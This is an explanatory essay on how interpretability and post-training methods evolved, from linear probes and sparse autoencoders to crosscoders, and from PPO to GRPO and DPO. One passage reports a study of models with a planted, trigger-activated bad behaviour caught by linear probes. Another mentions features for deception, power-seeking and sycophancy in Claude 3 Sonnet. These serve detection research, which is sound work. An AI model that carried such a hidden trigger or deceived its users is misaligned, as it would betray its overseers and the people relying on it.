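# Rapid turnover of techniques in interpretability and post-training research

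## What is being replaced, and what counts as replacement

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network. Post-training research shapes how a language model behaves after its initial training on large amounts of text. Both fields study the models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, and their leading methods have changed every year or two, sometimes within months. *Lecture 1* of Lambert's course on post-training roughly divides that field's recent history by year: imitation of good answers in 2023, a form of preference training that needs less compute in 2024, rewards from automatic checks in 2025, and training for long agent tasks in 2026. Newcomers from other disciplines have to decide what is worth learning when this year's method may be gone before a project ends. That decision depends on what "gone" means, and explaining this requires some terms.

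### Activations and directions

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Most current models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). The numbers a layer computes for one piece of input are that layer's activation.

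The usual description of this process comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token position has a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) compares it to a shared memory. Attention layers move information from one token position to another. MLP layers work on each position separately. They expand the vector into a longer list, whose entries are the neurons, apply a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and shrink the list back down.

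Researchers moved from studying neurons to studying features because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, usually taken to be a direction in the space of possible activations. One proposed reason that neurons respond to unrelated things is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by using overlapping directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, uses a stricter definition, under which a feature must both predict the presence of a concept and causally affect the model's behaviour. It treats straight directions as a useful approximation, since some concepts do not fit one.

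In an invented example, an activation has three numbers and the direction d = (0, 0.8, 0.6) stands for "this text is in French". Researchers read the property off an activation by taking its dot product with d, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. For the activation (0.5, 2.0, −1.0) the sum is 0 + 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0. For (3.0, −0.5, 0.5) it is 0 − 0.4 + 0.3 = −0.1. The first text scores as French and the second does not, although the second activation contains the largest number. In a real model the same sum runs over thousands of entries.

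### Linear probes

A simple way to find the direction is to train a linear probe, a classifier that detects one labelled property from a network's activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave the technique its usual form. They kept an image-recognition network fixed and fitted softmax(Wh + b) to the activations h at each layer, where W holds one direction per class, b is an offset, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. On ResNet-50, a standard image network, the probe's error on held-out images fell from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block, with almost no increases along the way. An even simpler method skips the fitting and subtracts the average activation of examples that lack the property from the average of those that have it.

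A good probe score is easy to overinterpret. In the same paper, an untrained network cut the error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%, because even random layers rearrange an image in ways that a classifier can use. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed training a second probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy from that of the real one, a correction that Barez and colleagues recommend.

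The subtraction does not show whether the model uses the information, because a probe may find a property that no later layer uses. One test is to erase the property and see whether the output changes. In the French example, subtracting 1.0 × d from the first activation leaves (0.5, 1.2, −1.6), whose dot product with d is zero. If the model's behaviour then changes, this is evidence that it relied on the erased information, provided that the erasure did not damage other concepts. If nothing changes, the model may have relied on a redundant copy of the information elsewhere.

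Perhaps none of this matters for plain detection. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models with a planted bad behaviour that a trigger in the prompt switches on. MacDiarmid and colleagues built a direction from little more than a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered once with yes and once with no. A randomly chosen input with the trigger scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time. They attribute this to an unusually large gap between the two groups of activations, so the figure may not hold for bad behaviour that nobody planted.

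### One prompt, two responses

After initial training, a model continues text but has no particular tendency to answer questions. In supervised fine-tuning, developers create that tendency by collecting prompts with good responses and training the model to predict those responses token by token.

The next step uses comparisons. Lambert's example prompt is "Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence." Response A explains that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Response B says that light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff". An annotator picks A, and the two responses and that choice form a preference pair.

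A language model can be treated as a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to possible responses. In a simplified example with only two possible responses, A and B, the fine-tuned model gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. A reward is a number that scores a response, and here it comes from a second network called a reward model. Developers train the reward model on many preference pairs, so that the probability of A being preferred to B is σ(reward of A − reward of B), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, that probability is about 0.82.

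Before any further training, the policy's expected reward is 0.4 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. A response's advantage is its reward minus the expected reward for that prompt, so A has an advantage of +0.9 and B has an advantage of −0.6. A reinforcement learning algorithm makes responses with positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. In the *Reinforcement Learning* chapter of his textbook, Lambert writes the core update as a score for the response multiplied by the change in the model's parameters that would make the response more probable. The algorithms in the chapter differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage and limit the size of each update.

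Training the policy to always choose A would be a mistake, because the reward model only approximates what people want. If the policy is optimized too hard, its scores can keep rising while quality falls, for instance because longer answers score better. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from a frozen reference model, usually the fine-tuned one. KL is the sum, over responses, of the new probability times the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability. Moving from (0.4, 0.6) to (0.9, 0.1) gives a KL of about 0.55 and raises the expected reward from 1.1 to 1.85. After subtracting the penalty, the net value is 1.57 with a penalty weight of 0.5, which is an improvement on the original 1.1, but only 0.75 with a weight of 2, which is worse.

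This whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. When a task has an answer that can be checked, such as a sum or a program with tests, a verifiable reward can replace the reward model.

### Four fates of a method

Newcomers to post-training soon hear claims like "GRPO replaced PPO." PPO, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), limits the size of each policy update, and as used for RLHF it needs an extra network, the value model, to estimate the expected score. GRPO, from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average score instead. This removes the value model but can keep PPO's limit on the update, and Lambert treats the two algorithms as close relatives.

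So the sentence is true of one component and misleading about the rest. A method can be abandoned, absorbed, demoted or revived. Researchers abandon a method when they drop it, as they did with the value model in GRPO. They absorb it when they keep it as part of its successor, as they did with PPO's update limit. They demote it when they keep using it for fewer jobs. Lambert reports that many adaptations of RLHF code for training reasoning with verifiable rewards switch off the KL penalty entirely, but it remains the main defence against over-optimization in preference training. Researchers revive a method when they take it up again after neglect, as they did with REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992. Early imitators of ChatGPT built on PPO, and several groups later found that REINFORCE-style algorithms did the job with less memory and simpler code.

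What happens to a technique can also depend on what it is used for. Linear probes were the subject of many papers between 2016 and 2019. Barez and colleagues now accept them for showing that information is present and for suggesting hypotheses, but reject them as sole evidence of mechanism. This lowers their standing as a tool for explaining models but hardly affects their use for detecting problems.

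A new technique can become popular without replacing an older one. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organisations including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, describe interpretability as a patchwork of tools for different levels of explanation. Probes test for a concept the researcher has already chosen. Sparse autoencoders look for concepts that nobody specified, by rebuilding each activation from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. Attribution graphs map how the active features contribute to one particular output. When researchers shift their attention from probes to attribution graphs, they are studying a different question, and probes can still be used to test for a chosen concept.

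Names add to the confusion because a new acronym can mark a very small change, as the title of *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) suggests. Lambert points out that even DPO, from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), has the same objective as PPO, the reward minus the KL penalty worked through above. DPO looks like a larger change because it trains directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model.

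### Five layers of what a researcher learns

For someone who learned PPO in 2022, only some of that knowledge therefore became less useful when GRPO arrived. How much depends on what they learned, which can be divided into five layers: the mathematics, the concepts, the methods, the software, and the knowledge of which results still stand.

The mathematics here is mostly linear algebra, probability and optimization, and it changes slowly. The dot product is the same in a 2016 probe and a 2026 survey, and the newer algorithms are still built on the 1992 update rule.

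Concepts are the ideas that methods use, such as a feature, a reward or an advantage. Hinton was already writing in 1986 about concepts spread across many units of a network. The terms for concepts are less stable than the concepts themselves, so a newcomer can know an idea and still misread a paper. *Definitions*, an appendix to Lambert's textbook, notes that "on-policy" strictly refers to data from the current version of the model, while people who work on preference training also use it for data from an earlier checkpoint. "Distillation" likewise has a broad sense and a narrow technical one.

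Methods are specific, named procedures, and most discussion of turnover is about them. Software also changes, on its own schedule. Circuit Tracer, a public library for attribution graphs, began with support for two small models and later added a third. According to Lindsey and colleagues, its first release used per-layer transcoders, which are sparse networks that each predict an MLP layer's output from its input, and support for transcoders that span several layers came later. Meanwhile, the research group EleutherAI released a separate library for the same purpose. Someone who already understands attribution graphs could still spend a week catching up with these software changes.

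The last layer is the hardest to learn from reading, because a paper's text stays the same after its claim has weakened. After 2017, for example, many researchers read a transformer's attention patterns as a view of its reasoning. From 2019 others disputed this, and Barez and colleagues cite evidence that attention weights correlate only weakly with causal importance. Textbooks help, but they also need revising as the field changes. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists GRPO among its additions for January 2025, eleven months after the method appeared, and records revisions to its treatment of policy gradients the following month.

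All this concerns an established academic from outside machine learning, perhaps a statistician, linguist or neuroscientist, who teaches, supervises and runs projects that last years. A four-year project that began in January 2023 would have passed through all of Lambert's phases. This academic may already have more relevant knowledge than they expect. Sparse autoencoders build on decades of work in sparse coding, and much of the early probing literature addressed linguists' questions about syntax and sentence structure. They probably lack the fifth layer, which full-time researchers can pick up in conversation but an outsider has to seek out.

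### Dates of first publication

Citation years can mislead about the pace, since they often refer to a later conference version. Barez and colleagues cite Alain and Bengio's paper under 2017, though it first appeared in October 2016. The table gives the month of first posting when a method's own paper supplies it. Otherwise, it gives only the year that the named survey or lecture assigns to early work on the method. Probes also have precursors in the classifiers that Gupta, Köhn and others trained on language representations in 2015.

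| Field | Method | First published | Source of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Linear probe | October 2016 | Alain and Bengio |
| Interpretability | Sparse autoencoder on language models | 2023 | Barez and colleagues |
| Interpretability | Transcoder | 2024 | Barez and colleagues |
| Interpretability | Attribution graph | 2025 | Barez and colleagues |
| Post-training | PPO | July 2017 | *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* |
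| Post-training | RLHF on language models | 2019 | Lambert |
| Post-training | DPO | May 2023 | *Direct Preference Optimization* |
| Post-training | GRPO | February 2024 | *DeepSeekMath* |

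## From neurons to sparse autoencoders, 2020–2024

Sparse autoencoders grew out of an attempt to explain an image-recognition network one neuron at a time. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims, which they called speculative: features are the basic units of a network and correspond to directions, weights connect features into circuits whose computation a person can follow, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. They admitted that their evidence for the third claim was anecdotal.

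Olah and colleagues' main example was InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Some neurons in one of its early layers respond to curved edges, each at a particular orientation. Images that the researchers generated to excite one of these neurons as strongly as possible contained curves. When they rotated photographs that excited one neuron, its response faded and the neuron for the next orientation began to respond. They also worked out a procedure for detecting curves from the weights, and weights they set by hand to follow that procedure behaved much like the originals. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) extended this work to reconstruct the network's whole curve-detection algorithm.

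Other neurons were harder to explain. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images generated to excite it show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, with no visible property in common. Such neurons, which researchers call polysemantic, make circuits hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

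One circuit in InceptionV1 suggested where polysemantic neurons come from. A neuron in a middle layer detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads this information over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Since cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, later layers can still tell them apart without a neuron reserved for cars. Olah and colleagues called this superposition. They noted that an n-dimensional space can hold only n perpendicular directions, but exponentially many that are almost perpendicular.

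### Three features in two dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) tested the idea in networks small enough to analyse completely. The researchers invented lists of feature values x and trained a network to compress each list into fewer numbers, h = Wx, and then reconstruct it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W is the direction that the network assigns to one feature. Because the researchers had made up the features, they could check exactly how the network stored them.

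Storing three features in two dimensions shows how superposition works. If the features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is three directions 120 degrees apart:

- d₁ = (1, 0)
- d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)
- d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Each direction has length one, and the dot product of any two is −0.5. Suppose only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, so that h = (1, 0). The dot products of h with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative numbers are interference, a false signal from features that share the space. ReLU turns them into zeros, and the network recovers (1, 0, 0) exactly.

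This fails when more than one feature is active at once. If the first two are both active, h = (0.5, 0.87) and the network recovers (0.5, 0.5, 0), which is half the correct value for each active feature. If all three are active, their directions cancel and h is zero.

The arrangement is worthwhile only if the features are rare enough. Suppose each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others, and always has a value of 1 when active. A network that gives two features a dimension each and ignores the third has an average squared error of p. The triangle has an average squared error of 1.5p² + 1.5p³. If features are active 5% of the time, the triangle reduces the error from 0.05 to about 0.004. If they are active half the time, its error is about 0.56, compared with 0.50 for ignoring one feature, so the triangle is worse.

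Elhage and colleagues saw the same pattern in training. When five features were often active, a network with two dimensions kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When features were rarely active, it arranged five equally important ones in a pentagon. Larger networks arranged features in opposite pairs, triangles and tetrahedra. Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions. In another experiment, a network with 40 neurons learned to approximate the absolute value of 100 rare features, so superposition can support some computation as well as storage.

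This showed that superposition can happen, but not how much of it occurs in language models, a question researchers disputed again in 2026. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the tidy geometry was partly specific to their toy networks, and said it was very unclear what would carry over to real ones.

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, saw three ways to deal with superposition if it was common: train networks that do not have it, find the overlapping directions in an ordinary network afterwards, or combine the two. They spent considerable time on the first and abandoned it. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explains why, using a network with a single neuron that is either on or off. Four equally common situations, A to D, each call for a different next token. If the neuron is on only in A, the network always gets A right but has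 to guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3 (about 0.82). If the neuron is on in both A and B, the network always has to guess between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2 (about 0.69). Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings even without superposition, so forcing a language model to use few neurons at a time would not give each neuron one meaning.

### The sparse autoencoder

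The remaining approach was to search for directions in an already trained network. In the triangle example, a researcher would see many two-number activations without knowing the three directions or which features were active. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network designed to recover both. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge proposed this use in a 2022 interim report, and two groups developed the idea the following year.

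The autoencoder has two parts. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a list of feature values:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)

The decoder rebuilds the activation from those values:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here Wₑ is a matrix of weights, b and bₑ are offsets, and each dᵢ is a direction of length one. The directions make up the dictionary, which usually has more entries than x has numbers. Training adjusts all of these together to reduce a loss with two terms:

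‖x − x̂‖² + α(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, pushes the dictionary to capture the information in the activation. This term alone cannot identify the features. In the triangle, the three directions add up to zero, so the activation (1, 0) equals both d₁ and 2d₁ + d₂ + d₃, and both reconstructions are perfect. The second term, the sparsity penalty, is α for the reconstruction with one active feature and 4α for the one with three, so it favors the first. The weight α sets how much sparsity counts relative to accurate reconstruction.

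Fixing the length of the directions prevents training from lowering the penalty without making the explanation any sparser. Otherwise, training could halve every feature value and double the length of every direction to compensate.

Because training uses no labels, the researcher ends up with thousands of unnamed directions and has to work out what each one means.

Bricken and colleagues tried several more powerful algorithms for this kind of problem but preferred the autoencoder, partly because it could handle billions of activations. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might extract features that the language model itself cannot use. An encoder with one matrix and a ReLU is about as powerful as the model's own MLP layers, so the model can plausibly use the features such an encoder finds.

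### Small models in 2023

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied sparse autoencoders to two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They worked mainly on the residual stream, which has 512 numbers per token in the smaller model and 1,024 in the larger. Their main comparison used dictionaries with twice as many entries as the stream has numbers. A training run took less than an hour on one graphics processor, so an academic group could do it. The 2024 ICLR conference version lists Huben first and Cunningham second, so the same work is cited under both names.

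"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" (2023) assessed whether features were interpretable with a procedure that Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had published that year. GPT-4 wrote a short description of each feature based on text fragments in which the feature was strongly active. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activity on each token of other fragments. The feature's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Among the first five features in one dictionary, one for the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, one for legal terms scored 0.19, and one that GPT-4 described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

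On average, the dictionary features scored well above single neurons, random directions and the directions found by principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding where data varies most. Their advantage shrank in later layers. By layer 4 of the smaller model, independent component analysis, an older method for separating mixed signals, did about as well, and in the final layer the dictionary features' advantage was minimal.

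A good description of a feature, like a good probe score, does not show that the model uses the feature, so Cunningham and colleagues also ran a causal test. They took sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob", and made variants that replaced Bob with another name. They then replaced the original sentence's feature values with the variant's, a few features at a time, until the model's predictions matched its predictions for the variant. This took fewer changes with dictionary features than with PCA directions.

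The dictionary missed a good deal of what the model needed. When the researchers replaced the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with their reconstructions, the model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, rose from 25 to 40. On MLP layers, the method also produced many dead features, which are dictionary entries that never became active.

Bricken and colleagues published their results a few weeks later, in October 2023. They studied a much simpler model, a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons, but trained their dictionaries on far more data, 8 billion activations compared with at most 50 million in Cunningham and colleagues' runs. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and they examined one with 4,096 features most closely.

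One sparse autoencoder feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% when it is strongly active. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and holding it at a high value made the model produce Arabic text after a list of numbers. No single neuron was equivalent to the feature, and the closest match responded to a mixture of non-English languages. A second model, trained from a different random start, yielded a feature whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the Arabic feature.

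The researchers had picked that example because it was easy to test. To assess typical features, one of them scored a small sample of 162 features and neurons without knowing which was which. The scoring used examples from the whole range of activation levels, because many neurons seem to have one meaning when judged only by the text that activates them most strongly. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable and 0 meant that the annotator could not form a hypothesis. Features also did better in automated tests with Claude. Claude was right 74% of the time when it used a feature's description to predict which tokens the feature made more likely, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing.

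The researchers were less sure how much of the model they had explained. When they replaced the neurons' activity with the reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the MLP layer's benefit to its predictions, and 94.5% with the largest dictionary. They warned that these figures did not measure how much of the model anyone understood, since some features were not cleanly interpretable.

There was also no obviously right number of features. The dictionary with 512 entries had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as text. The dictionary with 4,096 had three, and larger ones had more. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting and treated smaller dictionaries as summaries of larger ones. They had looked for a single measure of whether one dictionary was better than another but found none that satisfied them, a problem that later researchers using the method also faced.

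### Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024

Both papers were open to the obvious objection that their models were tiny. In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) addressed it by applying the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was selling at the time. According to a reader's summary of the paper, the team trained dictionaries of 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream at the model's middle layer. The largest had about 260 times as many features as the largest dictionary from the previous October.

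"Scaling Monosemanticity" judged interpretability in two stages. It first examined the text that activated some hand-picked features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge and one for brain science. It then used automated methods to check whether most features could be interpreted. The hand-picked cases showed that interpretable features existed in a large model, but only the automated check gave evidence of how typical they were.

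According to the reading notes *Mono Semanticity in Claude 3 Sonnet*, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and features responded to the same concept across languages and in both text and images. The share of dead features grew with the size of the dictionary, so the researchers found fewer than 34 million features.

The features that drew most attention concerned the model's behaviour. Willison (2024), a software developer who blogs about language models, highlighted features for sycophantic and sarcastic praise. Templeton and colleagues also found features for deception, power-seeking and security flaws in code. In the summary of *Scaling Monosemanticity*, they cautioned against reading much into the existence of such features, since a model that can represent lying may never lie. They could change the model's output by amplifying a feature, which is evidence that the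 model uses it but falls well short of a method for detecting lies.

### Shrinkage, sparsity and thresholds

While some researchers scaled the method up, others changed the encoder. Gated, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders appeared within months of each other in 2024, and each fixed a defect caused by the sparsity penalty or the ReLU.

Suppose a feature's true value is a and the autoencoder's estimate is f. If no other feature is involved, the loss is (a − f)² + αf, which is smallest at f = a − α/2. With α = 0.4, a feature with a true value of 2.0 is estimated as 1.8. The penalty αf is meant to switch off unnecessary features, but it also lowers the estimate for every active feature. Researchers call this shrinkage, and it makes reconstructions worse.

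Gated autoencoders address shrinkage by dividing the encoder's work between two parts. One selects which features are active, and the other estimates how large they are (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*). The sparsity penalty can then act on the selection without reducing the estimated sizes.

TopK autoencoders let researchers set sparsity directly. With the original loss, a researcher who wants about 50 active features has to try different values of α and count the active features each one produces. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest values for each input and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher can choose k = 50. Gao and colleagues introduced the method for language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*.

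JumpReLU autoencoders replace the ReLU's fixed threshold of zero with a learned one. Suppose the encoder's values before the ReLU are 2.0, 0.6 and 0.1, and the 0.1 is noise. An ordinary ReLU lets all three through. Training can remove the noise by lowering the offset by 0.5, but this also reduces the other two values to 1.5 and 0.1. A JumpReLU with a learned threshold of 0.5 sets everything below the threshold to zero and passes everything above it unchanged, giving 2.0, 0.6 and 0. On a second input with values of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, it would leave no features active. A TopK autoencoder with k = 2 would give the same result as the JumpReLU on the first input, but on the second it would leave two features active, because it always keeps the k largest values.

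Bussmann, Leask and Nanda introduced BatchTopK later in 2024 to relax TopK's fixed limit on features per input. It shares one allowance across a batch of inputs, so a complicated input can use more features than a simple one. They found that BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK, but got mixed results when they compared how much it and JumpReLU damaged the predictions of Google's Gemma 2 2B model.

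Better reconstruction also does not guarantee better features. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a later experiment on artificial data with 128 known features, in which TopK recovered 98.4% of them with k = 20 but only 23.4% with k = 50. Choosing k is easier than tuning α, but a poor choice can still miss most of the features, and nobody knows the correct k for a language model.

Most of what someone learned about the method in 2023 still applied after these changes. Every version had an encoder and a decoder, represented an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and was trained without labels to reconstruct the activation. The changes affected how the encoder decides which features are active. In the terms used above, the later versions absorbed the original autoencoder and dropped parts of its encoder or its penalty. Code, published dictionaries and comparisons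 became outdated faster, because a result for one version might not hold for the next.

### Google DeepMind's goals in April 2024

By spring 2024, sparse autoencoders had become the main focus of one of the largest interpretability teams. In an April progress update, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside networks, said its two main goals were scaling them to larger models and doing further basic science on them. The team also announced a forthcoming paper on an improved version. This was probably the gated autoencoder, since Conmy, Smith and Nanda wrote parts of the update and also co-wrote the gated autoencoder paper.

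In much of the update, DeepMind's researchers tested other people's recent suggestions. Anthropic's team had proposed ghost grads, a new way to reduce dead features, in January. The DeepMind researchers found that it did worse than the existing method of resetting dead features during training. They improved it until it was competitive, but then saw no compelling reason to switch. They adopted one of the training recommendations that Anthropic's team had made in February. A newcomer who had rewritten their code for each proposal as it appeared would have gained very little.

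Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* also dealt with longer-lasting questions. In it, Smith separated two problems that the autoencoder solves together, learning a good dictionary and working out which entries are active on a given input. He kept the dictionaries of trained autoencoders but replaced the encoders with a slower, stronger algorithm for finding the feature values. Reconstructions improved, which implied that the simple encoder had not been making full use of the dictionary. The best dictionary came from an autoencoder with about 99 active features per input, even when he limited the new algorithm to far fewer. This suggested that researchers had been training with too strong a sparsity penalty.

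Conmy and Nanda looked for a practical use of sparse autoencoders in steering, in which researchers add a direction to the residual stream to change what a model writes. In GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, a single feature for anger produced angry text more effectively than the original steering direction and did less damage to the model's other predictions. When the topic was weddings, a direction built from the obviously relevant features did notably worse than the original. They called the results tentative and wrote that they were uncertain how useful interpretability research, including work on sparse autoencoders, would be for AI safety. The team's own negative results reinforced this doubt in 2025.

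## Transcoders, crosscoders and attribution graphs, 2024–2025

A sparse autoencoder describes the activation at one point in a model, but it does not show how the model computes that activation from an earlier one. Suppose one autoencoder has a feature for Polish surnames at the input to an MLP layer, and another has a feature for a wider category at its output. To explain the second feature, a researcher would have to trace the first through the layer's neurons. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) argue that this may be infeasible, because a feature is typically a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

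Researchers can still measure the connection on a single text by changing the first feature and recording the effect on the second, but the result may not hold for another text. In a simplified case, a neuron computes ReLU(z + c), where z is the value of the surname feature and c is the rest of the neuron's input. If z is 2 and c is 0, raising z by 1 raises the output by 1, but if c is −5, the output stays at 0. A test on one text therefore cannot show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish ones always do.

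Three successors to the sparse autoencoder appeared between June 2024 and March 2025. They differ mainly in what they read and what they predict.

| Method | Reads | Predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | One activation | The same activation |
| Transcoder | The input to one MLP layer | The output of that layer |
| Crosscoder | Activations from several layers or models | The same activations |
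| Cross-layer transcoder | The residual stream at one layer | The MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones |

### Transcoders

For an MLP input x, a transcoder computes a list of feature values and uses them to predict the layer's output:

z = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

TC(x) = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Training reduces this loss:

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The transcoder keeps the sparse autoencoder's encoder, dictionary of directions and sparsity penalty, and changes only the target. Because it imitates the whole layer, it can replace the layer's neurons, which lets researchers study a connection between two features without going through thousands of neurons.

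The strength of a connection is the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder direction and the later feature's encoder direction. In an invented example with three numbers per activation, the decoder direction is (1, 0, 0.5) and the encoder direction is (0.4, 0.9, 0.4), so the strength is 0.4 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.6. If the earlier feature has an activation of 2, it contributes 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 to the later one. On another text, where its activation is 0.5, it contributes 0.3. The strength is 0.6 for every text, which is the general information that autoencoders could not provide.

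Dunefsky and colleagues used the same calculation to find which tokens activate a feature directly. For one feature in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". They could tell that the feature responded to European surnames, mostly Polish ones, without looking at any text that activated it.

"Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits" tested whether transcoder features were harder to interpret than autoencoder features. The researchers took 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an autoencoder trained on the same layer of Pythia-410M, and judged them without knowing which source each came from. They found 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features interpretable. The difference is too small to show that transcoders are better, but it suggests that their features are no less interpretable.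 The largest model in the study had 1.4 billion parameters.

### Crosscoders

Training a separate dictionary for each layer produces many duplicate features, because a feature can stay in the residual stream for many layers after the model computes it and appear in each layer's dictionary. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which separate autoencoders would find 13 features where the model has three.

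A crosscoder avoids this by using one list of feature values for several activations. For two activations, a and a′, it computes:

f = ReLU(Wa + W′a′ + c)

â = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

â′ = b′ + f₁d₁′ + f₂d₂′ + …

Each feature has a single value but a separate direction for each activation. The loss adds the two reconstruction errors to a sparsity penalty:

‖a − â‖² + ‖a′ − â′‖² + α Σ fᵢ(‖dᵢ‖ + ‖dᵢ′‖)

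Like an autoencoder, the basic crosscoder is trained to reconstruct its own input, but across several layers at once. Each additional layer adds another reconstruction term to the loss.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all the layers of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate autoencoders. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a clearly lower loss, but at large compute budgets it needed about twice as much computation to reach a given loss. The directions of many features also drifted from layer to layer, so a method that looked for the same direction in every layer would have missed some duplicates. The researchers described the work as preliminary, comparable to results presented at a lab meeting.

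### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

The two activations can also come from two different models. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of its base model, which had been pretrained but not fine-tuned. If only one model uses a feature, the feature's direction in the other model should have a length of zero. The relative lengths formed three clear groups. Most features were shared, and each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 features of its own. The researchers acknowledged that most of these model-specific features were not immediately interpretable.

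Six months later, *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed two ways the sparsity penalty can make shared features look specific to the fine-tuned model. The features that look specific to that model are therefore not a reliable list of what fine-tuning added.

The first is an extreme form of the shrinkage that affects sparse autoencoders. Suppose a feature with f = 1 contributes a vector of length 1.0 in the fine-tuned model and 0.15 in the base model. With α = 0.4, the penalty lowers the best length in each model by 0.2. That leaves 0.8 in the fine-tuned model and zero in the base model, since a length cannot be negative. The feature now seems exclusive to the fine-tuned model.

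The second involves splitting a shared feature in two. If one feature has directions of length 1 in both models and a value of 1, its penalty is α(1 + 1) = 2α. The crosscoder could instead use two features that are active on the same texts, one with a direction only in the base model and the other only in the fine-tuned one. Each has a penalty of α, so the total is again 2α. The loss therefore doesn't favor the shared feature, and the split version makes one concept look like two model-specific ones.

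Minder and colleagues tested for both problems in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. For each apparently chat-only feature, they calculated how much of its chat direction best explained the base model's activations, and divided this by the same figure for the chat model. A ratio near zero supports the claim that the feature is specific to the chat model, while a ratio near one means both models have it equally. To tell the two problems apart, they calculated the ratio separately for the part of the activation that the crosscoder reconstructed and the part it missed. Most of the original crosscoder's 3,176 apparently chat-only features were not specific to the chat model.

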